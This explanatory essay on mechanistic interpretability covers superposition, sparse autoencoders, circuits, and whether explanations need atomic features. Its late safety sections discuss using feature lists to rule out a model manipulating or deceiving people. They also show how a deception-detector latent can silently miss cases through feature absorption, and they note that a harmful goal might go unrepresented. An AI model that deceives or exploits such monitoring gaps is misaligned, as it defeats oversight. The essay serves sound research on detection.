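# Does understanding a neural network require atomic features, or only circuits a person can follow?

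## Features, circuits and the two standards

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough. They do not program the computations directly, and the finished numbers have no labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps for explaining such a network: divide it into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

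Researchers disagree about which parts to divide a neural network into when explaining it. Some hold that the parts must be atomic features, the indivisible variables the network computes with. Others accept larger or mixed variables, as long as the resulting explanation matches the network and a person can follow it.

### Inside a language model

A language model should continue the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. These intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*, and they differ from sentence to sentence. The multipliers in the computation are the *weights*, which are set during training and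 then stay the same for every sentence.

In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds its output for a token to a running total that starts as the token's embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

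Two kinds of layer take turns reading from the stream and adding to it. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from one token's stream to another's. In the example, something has to carry "Mary" from near the start of the sentence to the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one token at a time and consists of *neurons*. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at "to" into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and "Mary" should score highest.

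We can think of the activations at one place in the network as a point in a space with one axis per activation. For a layer of two neurons, the space is a plane, with the first neuron on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. The plane also contains diagonals, such as the line where both neurons are equally active. Any such line is a *direction*, and a network can use diagonals to carry information just as it can use axes.

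### Why single neurons mislead

A *feature* here is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a name has already appeared in a sentence. Interpretation would be easiest if each neuron stood for one feature, and some neurons come close. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves in one orientation and hardly at all to straight lines or sharp corners.

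Many other neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these had some subtle quality in common, Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a shared quality. Similarly, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Connections between such neurons are hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

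One explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues found what looked like an example in InceptionV1. A neuron in one layer detected cars fairly cleanly, by responding to windows above and wheels below. The next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so later layers can still distinguish them, and the network doesn't need a separate neuron for cars.

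Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. Their network receives a list x of invented features, each of which is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. It squeezes the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and b is a set of constants that training also adjusts. Training reduces the loss, which is the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features. Given five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were nearly always present stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four in two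 pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

The pentagon also shows the drawback of storing more features than there are dimensions. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with value 1, a reading along a neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, although the neighbour is absent. A reading along either of the two far directions gives about −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative constant in b can cancel the 0.31. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active with value 1, the reading for the absent feature between them is 0.62, while the readings for the two active features are only 0.19 each. This *interference* is tolerable only when features are sparse, so that few are active together. A version of the network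 without the ReLU, which could not filter out the interference, never stored more features than it had dimensions.

Real layers have many more than two dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. This makes superposition plausible in large networks, though Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results from toy models carry over.

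A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists other possible causes, including random noise during training, which can push a network to spread one feature over several neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a case without superposition, in which one neuron is either on or off and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each have their own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

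Superposition is one reason to look for directions rather than individual neurons. Another is that rotating the whole residual stream, and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the stream's individual axes have no special status. Older work on word embeddings had already suggested that directions carry meaning, since the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

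### Sparse autoencoders

If the features are directions, and outnumber the neurons, researchers need a way to recover them from the activations. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, the *encoder* turns an activation vector x into a list of coefficients c, and the *decoder* turns the coefficients back into an approximation x̂:

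c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

The directions f₁, f₂ and so on are the rows of the matrix M, and together they form the dictionary. (Bricken and colleagues gave the encoder and the decoder separate matrices.) Training adjusts M and b to reduce the loss

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the sizes of all the coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero. The constant α sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Cunningham and colleagues held every direction at the same length, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

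Each entry in the dictionary, with its coefficient and its direction, is a *latent*. Many papers call latents "features", but an SAE's learned latents may or may not match the features that the original network uses. Two numbers describe how finely an SAE divides things up. The *dictionary size* is the total number of latents. Bricken and colleagues, working on a layer of 512 neurons, trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. The *number of active latents* is how many coefficients are above zero for a given activation vector, usually averaged over many vectors. A larger α lowers this number and makes the reconstruction worse. A bigger dictionary can recover the lost accuracy, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that enlarging it leads, in the limit, to one latent for every data point, which explains nothing.

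Bricken and colleagues tried several cleverer algorithms for this kind of decomposition but settled on the SAE, partly because it is weaker. The exact version of the problem is computationally very hard, and a powerful solver might find structure that the network has no way of recovering. An SAE closely resembles an MLP layer, so the network's own layers can plausibly pick out whatever an SAE finds in the activations. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks really consist of features or features are merely a convenient description after the fact, though they thought that the recurrence of similar features in different models favoured the first view.

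### Circuits and ablation

A list of features does not explain how a network gets from input to output. In *Zoom In*, the early statement of how features and circuits fit together, Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called "deliberately speculative": features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, weights connect features into *circuits*, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They define a circuit as a part of the network made up of some features and the weights between them, such as the car detector with its windows and wheels. They argued that claims about circuits are testable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to the weights will do. In one test, they set the weights for curve detection by hand, following their own account of the circuit, and the result behaved much like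 the original neurons.

The term "circuit" has since broadened to mean any set of intermediate variables, with the connections between them, that together carry out a behaviour. The variables need not be features. The best-known example in a language model is the circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes such sentences using a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes two of these classes: "name-mover" heads are responsible for the right answer, "Mary", and "S-inhibition" heads suppress the wrong one, "John".

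Researchers use *ablation* to test whether a head matters. They measure how strongly the model favours "Mary" over "John" on the sentence, then run it again with the head's output replaced by a neutral value. If the preference for "Mary" shrinks, the model was relying on that head. The neutral value can be zero, the head's average output over many sentences, or its output on a different sentence, such as one with other names. Bereska and Gavves prefer the last option because it disturbs the model least. Later layers may never receive a zero from the head in normal use, so the model can fail for reasons unrelated to the task.

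Ablation works on latents as well. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that responds mainly to apostrophes. When they subtracted it from the residual stream, the model's score for "s" fell more than any other. That letter follows the apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives.

A null result is harder to interpret. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough, removing one doesn't change the model's answer, even though both help produce it. Researchers can catch some of these cases by reversing the experiment. They start from a sentence on which the model gives a different answer, insert one head's output from the original sentence, and check whether the model now gives the original answer.

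There are three tests for a whole circuit. It is *faithful* if it reproduces the full model's behaviour, *complete* if it includes everything the model uses for that behaviour, and *minimal* if it contains nothing unnecessary. Wang and colleagues measured all three for their circuit of 26 attention heads. The results supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

### The two standards

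Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. This definition does not specify what someone must know about the mechanisms.

According to the *atomic-feature standard*, a person understands a network only after finding its atomic features, those that do not break down into simpler features the network also uses. Suppose an SAE has a latent for blue squares. The latent is *monosemantic*, since a person can say in two words what it responds to. But if the network also uses "blue" and "square" separately, the latent is *composite*, and by this standard the person does not yet understand the network. Bereska and Gavves include the requirement in their definition of features as units that "cannot be further decomposed into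 simpler independent factors". Researchers use "atomic" in different senses, but Sharkey and colleagues report broad agreement that how to divide networks into atomic units remains a central problem.

The *circuit standard* applies to the explanation as a whole. Its variables may be attention heads, neurons, latents or combinations of these, so the blue-square latent is acceptable as it stands. The circuit must be faithful to the network, and a person must be able to follow it from input to output. The circuit for John and Mary is this kind of explanation. Its parts are whole attention heads, which can be polysemantic, and researchers support it by intervening on those heads and observing what happens to the model's answer.

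It is an open question whether circuits made of composite variables can be faithful and easy to follow. If they can, researchers can meet the circuit standard without searching for atomic features. Otherwise, they have to find atomic features first, and the two standards require the same work.

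## What it means for a feature to be atomic

Researchers describe the units they hope to find in a network as monosemantic, disentangled, atomic or canonical. A unit can have one of these properties without the others.

A *monosemantic* unit need not be atomic, as the latent for blue squares showed. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) warns that researchers sometimes assume monosemantic units are atomic.

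An atomic unit need not be monosemantic either. Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives the example of a variable that counts passes through a loop in a computer program. The counter has one simple job, yet it matches nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had such a variable, someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would struggle to name it. Smith also doubts that "one meaning" is a clear idea. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and it is hard to say whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog".

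In a *disentangled* representation, separate units track separate ways the data vary, so changing an object's colour does not affect the units for its shape. Latents for whole coloured shapes are not disentangled, because when a blue square turns red, one latent switches off and another switches on, and both carry the shape as well as the colour. Bricken and colleagues note that work on disentanglement usually looks for as many factors as the space has dimensions, whereas superposition implies more features than dimensions. Disentanglement describes how units relate to one another, so a disentangled unit can still be composite. For example, a set of units might track the lighting in a photograph separately from everything else, while the network uses the light's brightness and tint for different purposes.

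*Canonical* is the most demanding of the four. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its units divides into smaller components, and complete if it leaves out no necessary feature. A dictionary with "red" and "blue" but no "green" would be atomic but incomplete. Unique means that there is only one such set. Atomicity is therefore a property of each unit, while completeness and uniqueness are properties of the whole set.

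### A formal definition

Calling a feature indivisible requires a rule for what counts as dividing it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, supply one. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a vector of d numbers to each input in some subset of all inputs. The feature is active on that subset. It is *reducible* if some rotation R and some constant shift c turn its vector into two shorter vectors, a and b:

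Rf + c = (a, b)

where a and b meet at least one of two conditions on the inputs that activate f:

- The feature is *separable*: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The two parts are statistically independent, so the value of one gives no information about the other.
- The feature is a *mixture*: its distribution is a sum of two that do not overlap, and one of them has fewer dimensions because b stays at zero there. The intended case is a pair of features that are never active together.

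The latitude and longitude of place names might be separable. A representation of dog breeds with one axis per breed would be a mixture, since a dog has only one breed. If no rotation and shift makes a feature separable or a mixture, the feature is *irreducible*.

A one-dimensional feature is always irreducible, because a single number cannot be split into two lower-dimensional vectors. A blue-square latent would therefore count as irreducible if we tested it by itself. We have to apply the definition to all the coloured shapes together to see that it is composite. The vectors for those shapes then separate into a colour part and a shape part, provided that colour and shape are independent in the data.

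There may also be more than one way to divide a feature into irreducible parts. Suppose a two-dimensional feature has a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. Its coordinates along any pair of perpendicular axes are independent, so the definition allows infinitely many ways to divide it into one-dimensional parts and gives no reason to prefer one.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues also measure degrees of reducibility. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b that any rotation achieves:

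S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information is the number of bits you learn about one part of the feature by knowing the other. A value near zero means the feature is nearly separable. The mixture index is the largest share of inputs on which any single linear function of the feature, v·f + c, is close to zero relative to its typical size. A high value suggests a mixture.

### The circle of weekdays

Some features that score as irreducible have more than one dimension. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two language models, Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle. If Monday is at angle zero and k counts the days after it, an ideal version of the circle puts each day at

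(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Tuesday and Sunday both have a horizontal coordinate of about 0.62, so this coordinate alone cannot distinguish them. It does restrict the vertical coordinate to about 0.78 or −0.78, so the two coordinates are not independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. The circle is also not mostly a mixture, because no straight line passes through more than two of the seven points.

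Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and looking at what each group contributed to the activations. An SAE has trouble representing a circle because each latent can only add a positive amount of one direction. Covering the plane with a few latents would require several to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so the SAE instead learns many latents pointing to different parts of the circle. Whereas composite latents are too big to be atoms, a monosemantic latent for "Monday" would be too small, because it represents only part of the irreducible feature.

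In the weekday group, even the most favourable rotation left 0.95 bits of shared information. Out of 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2, the weekdays ranked 9th and the months 28th on a score that combined the two indices. When the same indices were combined in another way, the weekdays ranked 8th and the months 105th.

These scores describe the shape of the activations, which may differ from what the network uses. To test what models use, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 has the circle too but answered only 8 correctly, so having the circle isn't enough to do this arithmetic. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of that activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted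 the models' answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the point's angle. Mistral also placed phrases such as "very late on Monday" partway towards Tuesday.

The interventions are good evidence that these two models use the plane as a unit for this task, but they don't show that such features are common. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable ones, and they could not tell whether few exist or their method misses them.

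### Why sparsity favours composites

The weekday latents are fragments, but training can also produce latents that combine several features. Smith describes a network that represents three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, triangle, square), each with its own direction. An SAE can describe every coloured shape with six latents, two active at a time, or with nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time.

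We can compare what the two dictionaries cost for a blue square. Let b be the direction for blue and q the direction for square, both of length 1 and at right angles, and let the activation be x = b + q. The dictionary of six gives blue and square a coefficient of 1 each:

penalty = 1 + 1 = 2

In the dictionary of nine, the blue-square latent points along b + q. The vector b + q has length √2, so a direction of length 1 must be (b + q)/√2, and its coefficient must be √2:

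penalty = √2 ≈ 1.41

Both dictionaries reconstruct x perfectly, so their training losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. This penalty is 2α for the atoms and √2α for the composite, which gives the composite the lower loss.

The encoder can also detect the combination with a single unit. If the encoder and decoder have separate weights, the blue-square latent can compute

ReLU(√2(b + q)·x − √2)

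For a blue square, the product (b + q)·x is 2 and the result is √2, as required. For a blue circle, the product is 1 and the result is zero. For a red circle, the product is zero, and the ReLU sets the negative result to zero. Of the coloured shapes, only blue squares activate the latent.

A composite reduces the penalty even when the directions aren't perpendicular. Its coefficient is the length of the summed vector, which is never greater than the sum of the separate lengths and is smaller whenever the directions differ. The reduction grows with the number of properties. Four perpendicular properties of length 1 add 4 to the penalty as atoms but √4, or 2, as a composite. Some newer SAEs replace this penalty with a limit on the number of active latents, but a composite of two properties still uses one latent where the atoms use two.

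Composite latents require a larger dictionary. Representing four properties with three values each takes 12 atomic latents or 81 composite ones, so only a large SAE has room for many composites. Leask and colleagues use the colour and shape example to explain why enlarging a dictionary may move it further from atomic features. SAEs do not always favour composites, however. Suppose a layer has two groups of nine features, with exactly three active in each group at a time. Each group has 84 possible sets of three, so one latent per combination would take 84 × 84 = 7,056 latents instead of 18. An SAE with a few hundred latents could not cover them all.

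Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the prediction on artificial data built from sets of features that occur together. Their model had only two hidden dimensions, so they could plot the directions. Their SAEs learned composed features, which confirms that the incentive can determine what an SAE learns. A model this small cannot show how often this happens in language models.

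### Feature splitting

In *feature splitting*, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller SAE. Bricken and colleagues saw this with base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for base64 text, the SAE with 4,096 had three, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more. Of the three in the SAE with 4,096 latents, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text.

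The distinction between letters and digits affects the model's predictions. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so one token of digits seldom follows another. The latent for digits therefore gives digits much lower scores as the next token.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes splitting in hierarchies of concepts, such as "math" into "algebra" and "geometry", and reports that it does not happen reliably. Bricken and colleagues likewise found that latents merged as well as split, forming a structure more complicated than a tree.

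Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the finest latents are closest to the network's real features. On this view, the network has a set of "true features" that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return. Many of these features lie in tight clusters because they have similar effects on the output, and a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one latent. The hundreds of latents for "the" in different kinds of text, such as physics or mathematics, would then correspond to hundreds of features in the network.

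Bricken and colleagues argue that a model may predict better with a dedicated feature for "the" in physics text than with separate features for "the" and "physics". With separate features, the word "the" raises the scores of words that tend to follow it, and the physics context raises the scores of physics words. The score for "Lagrangian" after "the" in a physics text is the sum of these two effects. If the best score is higher than that sum, the model can reach it with the dedicated feature but not with the separate ones. Bricken and colleagues thought this was happening to some extent, but they acknowledged that the sparsity penalty might also be pushing their SAE towards overly specific latents.

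In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) argued instead that split latents are composites of a smaller set of atoms. In his account, the network has separate features for "the", for mathematical prose and for topics such as topology. A small SAE uses its spare latents for the most common combination, "the" in mathematical prose. A larger one also has room for "the" in mathematical prose about topology. The latents become more specific as the dictionary grows, although the network's features have not changed. Till added that common combinations may take up latents that could represent rare features. In his smallest example, an SAE with three latents learns two frequent features and their combination, and misses a rare third feature.

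Much of the evidence fits both views. The latents for "the" have similar directions, so they could be distinct features with similar effects or composites that share a part. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, a latent for "the" in machine-learning text raised the scores of "dataset" and "classifier". Either a dedicated feature or the sum of a "the" feature and a "machine learning" feature would do this.

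Better tests compare a suspected composite with its parts. Till proposed checking whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is close to a combination of the directions for "the" and for mathematical prose. Leask and colleagues later found that many latents break down into interpretable parts. The argument about "Lagrangian" suggests also comparing effects on the output. If a latent's effect equals the sum of its parts' effects, the network gains nothing from a separate feature.

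Till also suggested penalizing directions that are not perpendicular. If the atoms are nearly perpendicular, the penalty should discourage overlapping composites without much loss of accuracy. A commenter on Till's essay tried this on a one-layer model, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about 17 and 18 latents active respectively. This result is encouraging but preliminary, because it shows that more nearly perpendicular directions can describe the activations almost as well, but not that the network uses them. Till noted that too strong a penalty could also hide real features with similar directions.

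Circular features could also cause splitting. Bricken and colleagues suggested that some features may be curves or surfaces that no finite list of directions describes uniquely. A larger dictionary could divide such a curve into shorter pieces. The finest pieces would not be the true features, nor would the broader ones be composites of simpler directions.

### Eggs, cubes and the meaning of "feature"

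Part of this disagreement comes from the word "feature", which researchers use in three senses. When asked for a definition, many describe features as the basic variables of the algorithm that a network runs, like the variables that a programmer tries to recover from compiled software. In experiments, the word usually means a noticeable property of the input that the network represents and that researchers can change to alter the network's behaviour in a sensible way. In theoretical work, researchers often define the features in advance. The toy models of superposition, for example, receive a list of invented features as input.

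A latent for "the" in physics can easily be a feature in the experimental sense. Whether it is one of the algorithm's basic variables is much harder to establish, even in small networks. One group of researchers studied a network that adds numbers which wrap around, like hours on a clock. They checked every possible input and concluded that its MLP layer multiplies sines and cosines. A later hypothesis was that the layer performs the multiplication through the identity

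xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

with straight-line segments approximating the squares. Further analysis showed that the layer approximates a trigonometric integral instead. The researchers had known from the start what the layer produced, but they had to revise their account of how it did so.

A simpler example shows how several descriptions can fit the same network. Imagine a network that looks at a picture and reports whether it contains a blue egg, a blue cube, a red egg or a red cube. Suppose one layer represents colour as c, which is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and shape as s, which is 1 for an egg and −1 for a cube. The next layer could compute its four scores as follows:

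- blue egg: c + s
- blue cube: c − s
- red egg: −c + s
- red cube: −c − s

A picture of a blue egg gives scores of 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the network answers correctly. This description has two variables, colour and shape. We could instead use four variables, one for each kind of object, and say that the network gives the answer whose variable is active. If we had tested only twenty pictures, we could even write a twenty-row table of pictures and their answers. All three descriptions match the network on those pictures.

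The descriptions differ in which pictures they cover. The table covers only our twenty pictures. The four object variables also cover new pictures of the same objects, but if none of the twenty had shown a red cube, we would have had no reason to define a variable for red cubes. With variables for colour and shape, we could still have predicted the network's response to a red cube from its responses to the other three objects.

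Colour and shape may not be the atoms, because a realistic network would probably use other clues too. Blue eggs might tend to be furry and blue cubes slightly translucent. If the network also represents these properties, the activations for the four kinds of object no longer lie in the plane of colour and shape, and a description with only those two variables loses information. Four latents, one for each kind of object, could then reconstruct the activations more accurately and more sparsely, even though colour and shape still account for most of the network's behaviour. A still larger SAE might assign a latent to each picture.

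Whether colour is atomic therefore depends partly on the network. If another part of the network also uses c to determine whether the object is red, the colour variable explains both behaviours, while the object variables explain the second only by combining "red egg" and "red cube". Researchers can also change c alone and check whether the network's response to shape stays the same. Like the experiments on the weekday circle, this provides evidence about the network beyond how well a description fits its activations.

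Other parts of the answer depend on researchers' choices, including which inputs they consider, because the statistical definition is sensitive to the data. If nearly all the blue objects in the data were eggs, colour and shape would no longer be independent, and dividing the activations into those two parts would fail the test for separability even if the network's weights were the same. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and that the degree of reducibility it yields may be subjective. Researchers also decide how much error to accept, which determines whether they can leave out furriness.

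Once these choices are fixed, experiments on the network can help determine whether a variable divides further. There may still be more than one set of atoms, as with the round Gaussian cloud. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts for a network to represent. Bussmann and colleagues compare choosing units to choosing between studying cells and studying whole organisms. They found that a latent for Albert Einstein divides into parts such as science, fame and Germany. They do not claim that these parts are the true atoms, and they suggest that "Einstein" may be the more useful unit in some contexts.

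## Reasons for requiring atomic features

Atomic features are hard to identify, and a network may not have a unique set of them. Anyone who insists on finding them needs a reason to think that more easily identified units aren't enough.

### Dividing memory into variables

One reason comes from an analogy with computer programs. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares interpreting a network to working out what a compiled program does without its source code. The weights correspond to the program's instructions and the activations to its memory.

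The argument starts from the fact that nobody can understand a network by going through its possible states, because their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even if each neuron in a layer of 100 could only be on or off, the layer would have 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. Considering only realistic inputs doesn't help much because, as Olah points out, another object could enter almost any photograph from any side.

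A program's memory also has an enormous number of possible states, but programmers understand programs by dividing the memory into variables and working out what each one means. We can't learn much from an instruction such as y = x + 5 until we know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so we have to understand both activations to understand the weight. Olah concludes that, apart from special cases such as transformers with only attention layers, researchers must break activations into "independently understandable pieces". With 100 such pieces, a person has 100 meanings to learn instead of 10³⁰ states.

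However, a piece can be understood on its own without being indivisible. Suppose a payroll program stores each date as the number of days since 1 January 1970. Someone who labels this variable "date" can follow the code that sorts payments from oldest to newest. If another part of the program works out the month to pay a December bonus, the date is composite, but the label is still correct and the sorting code is as easy to follow as before.

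Olah rejects defining a feature as any function of the input, because a "car and cat detector" would then count as a feature, just like a car detector. His objection applies to arbitrary combinations of unrelated things, but not clearly to a latent for blue squares, which have something in common that a person can name.

Defenders of atomic features can reply that composite features bring back the exponential growth, because each added property multiplies the number of combinations. A person who had only the composites would have far too many meanings to learn.

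The number of units matters less if they follow a pattern. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes families of similar features that differ in one or two respects, such as neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. A person can understand the whole family through two variables, token and language, without studying every member. Finding this pattern is a little like finding simpler features for token and language, although the network may not use the two separately.

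The analogy with programs therefore gives researchers a reason to divide activations until they have a manageable number of units or families, but no reason to divide them further into atomic units. The analogy does support requiring reliable units, because if a variable's label is wrong in some cases, every weight connected to that variable becomes misleading.

### Listing every feature

A more ambitious argument concerns safety. People want to know that a model will never manipulate them, but tests can't establish this, because they cover only a sample of inputs and the model might behave differently on an unfamiliar one. But its behavior on every input presumably comes from its features. If researchers had a complete list of features and could check each one, they might be able to rule out manipulation without trying every input.

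Olah writes that a complete set of features might give researchers "a hook to enumerate over". He calls this a "vague, highly speculative idea" that would require solving superposition and making interpretability work on very large models. He refers readers to *Toy Models of Superposition* for a fuller sketch.

Atomic features would make such a list more useful. A list of composites learned from data could omit a dangerous combination that never occurred in the data, just as we had no reason to define a variable for red cubes when none of the twenty pictures contained one. A list of atoms would at least include the parts of the missing combination.

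However, checking each feature separately can miss harmful combinations. A model may be harmful because it combines a feature for toxic chemicals with one for step-by-step instructions, even if each is harmless alone. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so researchers could not inspect every pair by hand, let alone larger combinations. They would also have to study circuits to understand how the network combines its features.

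Smith objects that the plan works only if every important property is an explicit feature that people can interpret. He distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent many variables as directions, from a strong version, that the network's whole computation consists of operations on such directions. Smith thinks the evidence for the weak version is good. Finding many explicit features supports that version, but a guarantee needs something closer to the strong one.

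Smith illustrates the difference with AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It might choose move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep gave better results for A. Some variable presumably records the choice, but there may be no variable that represents the reason for it. Smith doubts that language models contain a literal search like this and uses it only as a clear example. He also gives the example of animals, which have many separate behaviours that together promote reproduction, although nothing in the animal need represent reproduction as a goal. If a model pursued a harmful goal without representing it, researchers could check every feature on a complete list and find nothing wrong.

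Researchers would also have difficulty telling when the list was complete. Models can recite facts for which researchers have found no latent, so researchers have suspected that their dictionaries are missing features. As Smith notes, this inference assumes that a model can store a fact only by giving it an explicit feature. Some entries, such as Smith's loop counter, might also be impossible to classify as safe or unsafe.

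One possible reply is to offer a narrower guarantee. Olah suggests that perhaps only "deliberate" failures matter, though he finds it very unclear how to define them. A model that is trying to deceive someone may well represent what that person believes, and this representation would be on the list of features. That is plausible, but the chess example shows that a system can plan without representing its reasons explicitly. Smith accepts that features can help researchers find examples of worrying behaviour, but he objects to treating a list of features as proof that there is none.

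This argument comes closest to supporting atomicity itself, because only a list of parts can cover combinations that nobody has seen. But the plan depends even more on the list being complete and every item being interpretable, and features can be atomic without meeting either condition.

### Detectors that miss cases

Composite latents can also make other latents unreliable. Suppose a safety team wants an alarm that goes off whenever a text involves deception, and their SAE has a latent that seems to respond to exactly that. The network represents deception with a direction d and exams with a direction e, both of length 1 and at right angles. Because sparsity favours composites, the SAE also has a latent for deception in exams. The other two latents can then compute

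deception: ReLU((d − e)·x)

exams: ReLU((e − d)·x)

For deception outside exams, x = d and the deception latent has a value of 1. For cheating in an exam, x = d + e, so both atomic latents are zero and only the composite is active. If 40 out of 100 deceptive texts are about exams, the alarm catches the other 60 and misses all 40. The texts that activate the deception latent are all deceptive, so reading them doesn't reveal that the alarm misses any. If the SAE had only the two atomic latents, it would have to use the deception latent for all 100 texts.

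This example is hypothetical, but Chanin and colleagues found a similar failure in real SAEs. A latent for a general feature stays inactive in some cases because a more specific latent represents that feature instead. They call this *feature absorption*.

The researchers studied the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. They prompted the language model Gemma-2-2B with some words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. For each letter, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a property from the activations. They then looked for the SAE latent that best matched the probe. None of the SAEs did as well as the probes. In SAEs with few active latents, the first-letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words.

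One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short". Another latent, which responded to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe for S as the first latent's, but its activation on "short" was about five times the first latent's usual level, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for "S" far more than ablating any other latent did. When Chanin and colleagues first removed its component along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The latent for "short" therefore supplied the information about the first letter.

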